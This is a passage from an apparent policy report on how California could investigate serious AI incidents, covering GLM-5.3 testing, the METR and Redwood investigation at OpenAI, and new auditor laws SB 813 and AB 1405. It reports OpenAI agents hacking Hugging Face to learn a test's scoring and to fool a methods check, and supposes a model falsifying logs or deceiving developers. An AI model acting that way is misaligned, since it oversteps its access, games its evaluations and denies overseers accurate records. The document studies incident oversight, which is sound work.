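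Other researchers can check this finding because anyone can download and run GLM-5.3. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, describes how Z.ai set up its own tests. In some of them, the company replaced automatic checks against cheating with an AI agent that inspects the answers, because the old checks had rejected valid work. An outsider who doubts the results can rerun the tests with the original checks.

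The finding still isn't evidence of a reportable incident. Reasoning about training isn't the same as deceiving a developer, and the model seemed to be trying to serve Z.ai's aims. Testing the finished model also can't show what happened at Z.ai during training. If an earlier version had falsified its logs, Z.ai would have the records, but people who downloaded the final weights wouldn't.

Outsiders also have to wait for the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing them because of cybersecurity risks and planned to do so about two weeks after it began selling access to the model. During such a delay, researchers can question the model but can't examine it directly. If a lab never releases a model, they can't question it or examine it.

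### The investigation at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research suggests how much work it takes to check a serious incident when the developer cooperates. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the resulting analysis at 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account.

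The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI, which is 40% of the largest fine California could impose for one unreported incident.

The investigators needed more than one visit. They returned once to ask how OpenAI had put together the data, and again after pointing out that it was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set of transcripts. An office that received one batch of documents from Seoul and could not follow up might never learn what was missing.

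The repeated visits also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had at first mistaken an important agent's name for the name of a phase in the agents' project. They eventually concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Early accounts had suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The agents were trying to fool a check on their methods that, as far as the investigators knew, OpenAI had never installed. A developer writing a "short and plain statement" within 15 days, let alone 72 hours, might not know any of this.

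OpenAI limited the period under investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, but METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

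Those limits excluded some of what a state would most need to know. To work out when California's deadline began, the attorney general would have to find out what OpenAI's staff knew when they first detected irregular activity in May, more than a month before the period the investigators studied.

METR's work also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions. An attorney general doesn't need an invitation, so has less reason to worry about this, but would probably get much less help from the company's engineers.

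OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so outsiders couldn't have run the experiments on it that Apollo ran on GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can let outsiders investigate and withstand the publicity. That might persuade a lab in Seoul to do the same, but neither state can require it to.

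### California's new auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that could eventually supply people to do this work. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

Neither system is ready. SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria, and AB 1405 gives it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Newsom's September order brought those deadlines forward to 1 May 2027 for the criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register. No verification organisation can yet use the designation to help Cal OES with an incident.

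The larger problem is that the law doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating a model in California, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A lab in Seoul that wants to hide an accident can therefore decline verification.

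Even if the lab hired an auditor, California might not learn the result. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give its report to the company it audited. Verification organisations must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at particular companies. The agency may investigate auditors suspected of breaking AB 1405, but AB 1405 gives it no power over the developers they audit.

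AB 1405 could help indirectly because it prohibits registered auditors from preventing or punishing whistleblowing by employees in specified circumstances. An auditor's employee who saw evidence of a concealed accident in Seoul might therefore be freer to tell California than one of the lab's own engineers, though Korean law and the employee's contract could still restrict disclosure.

The new bodies would most help a foreign lab that wanted officials to believe it. Suppose the Seoul lab reports the broken wrist, but Cal OES suspects that the model also deceived its developers. The lab could invite a designated organisation to examine the logs in Korea and send California only its conclusions. This would protect the lab's secrets and spare Cal OES from analysing thousands of transcripts. It would work less well in Hangzhou, because China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information,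 which might include a written conclusion.

Officials would have to consider how much to trust the conclusions. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, objected that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of an organisation's methods. The group had its own reasons to oppose the bill, but the criticism is fair. Investigating an incident also takes different skills from assessing a model's general risks, and the statute doesn't require applicants to have investigated one before.

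The alliance also predicted that companies would feel pressure to get audits, because courts may treat an audit as relevant in lawsuits over harm. That pressure would be much weaker on a foreign lab that didn't expect to face a California court.

Newsom's order asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers. The recommendations the governor published in November would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If legislators adopted them, a verifier might see an accident with an unreleased model as it happened. California would still need a way to get the verifier into a lab in Seoul. The most practical way would be to make access a condition of selling models in the state, but this would not affect a lab that sells nothing there.
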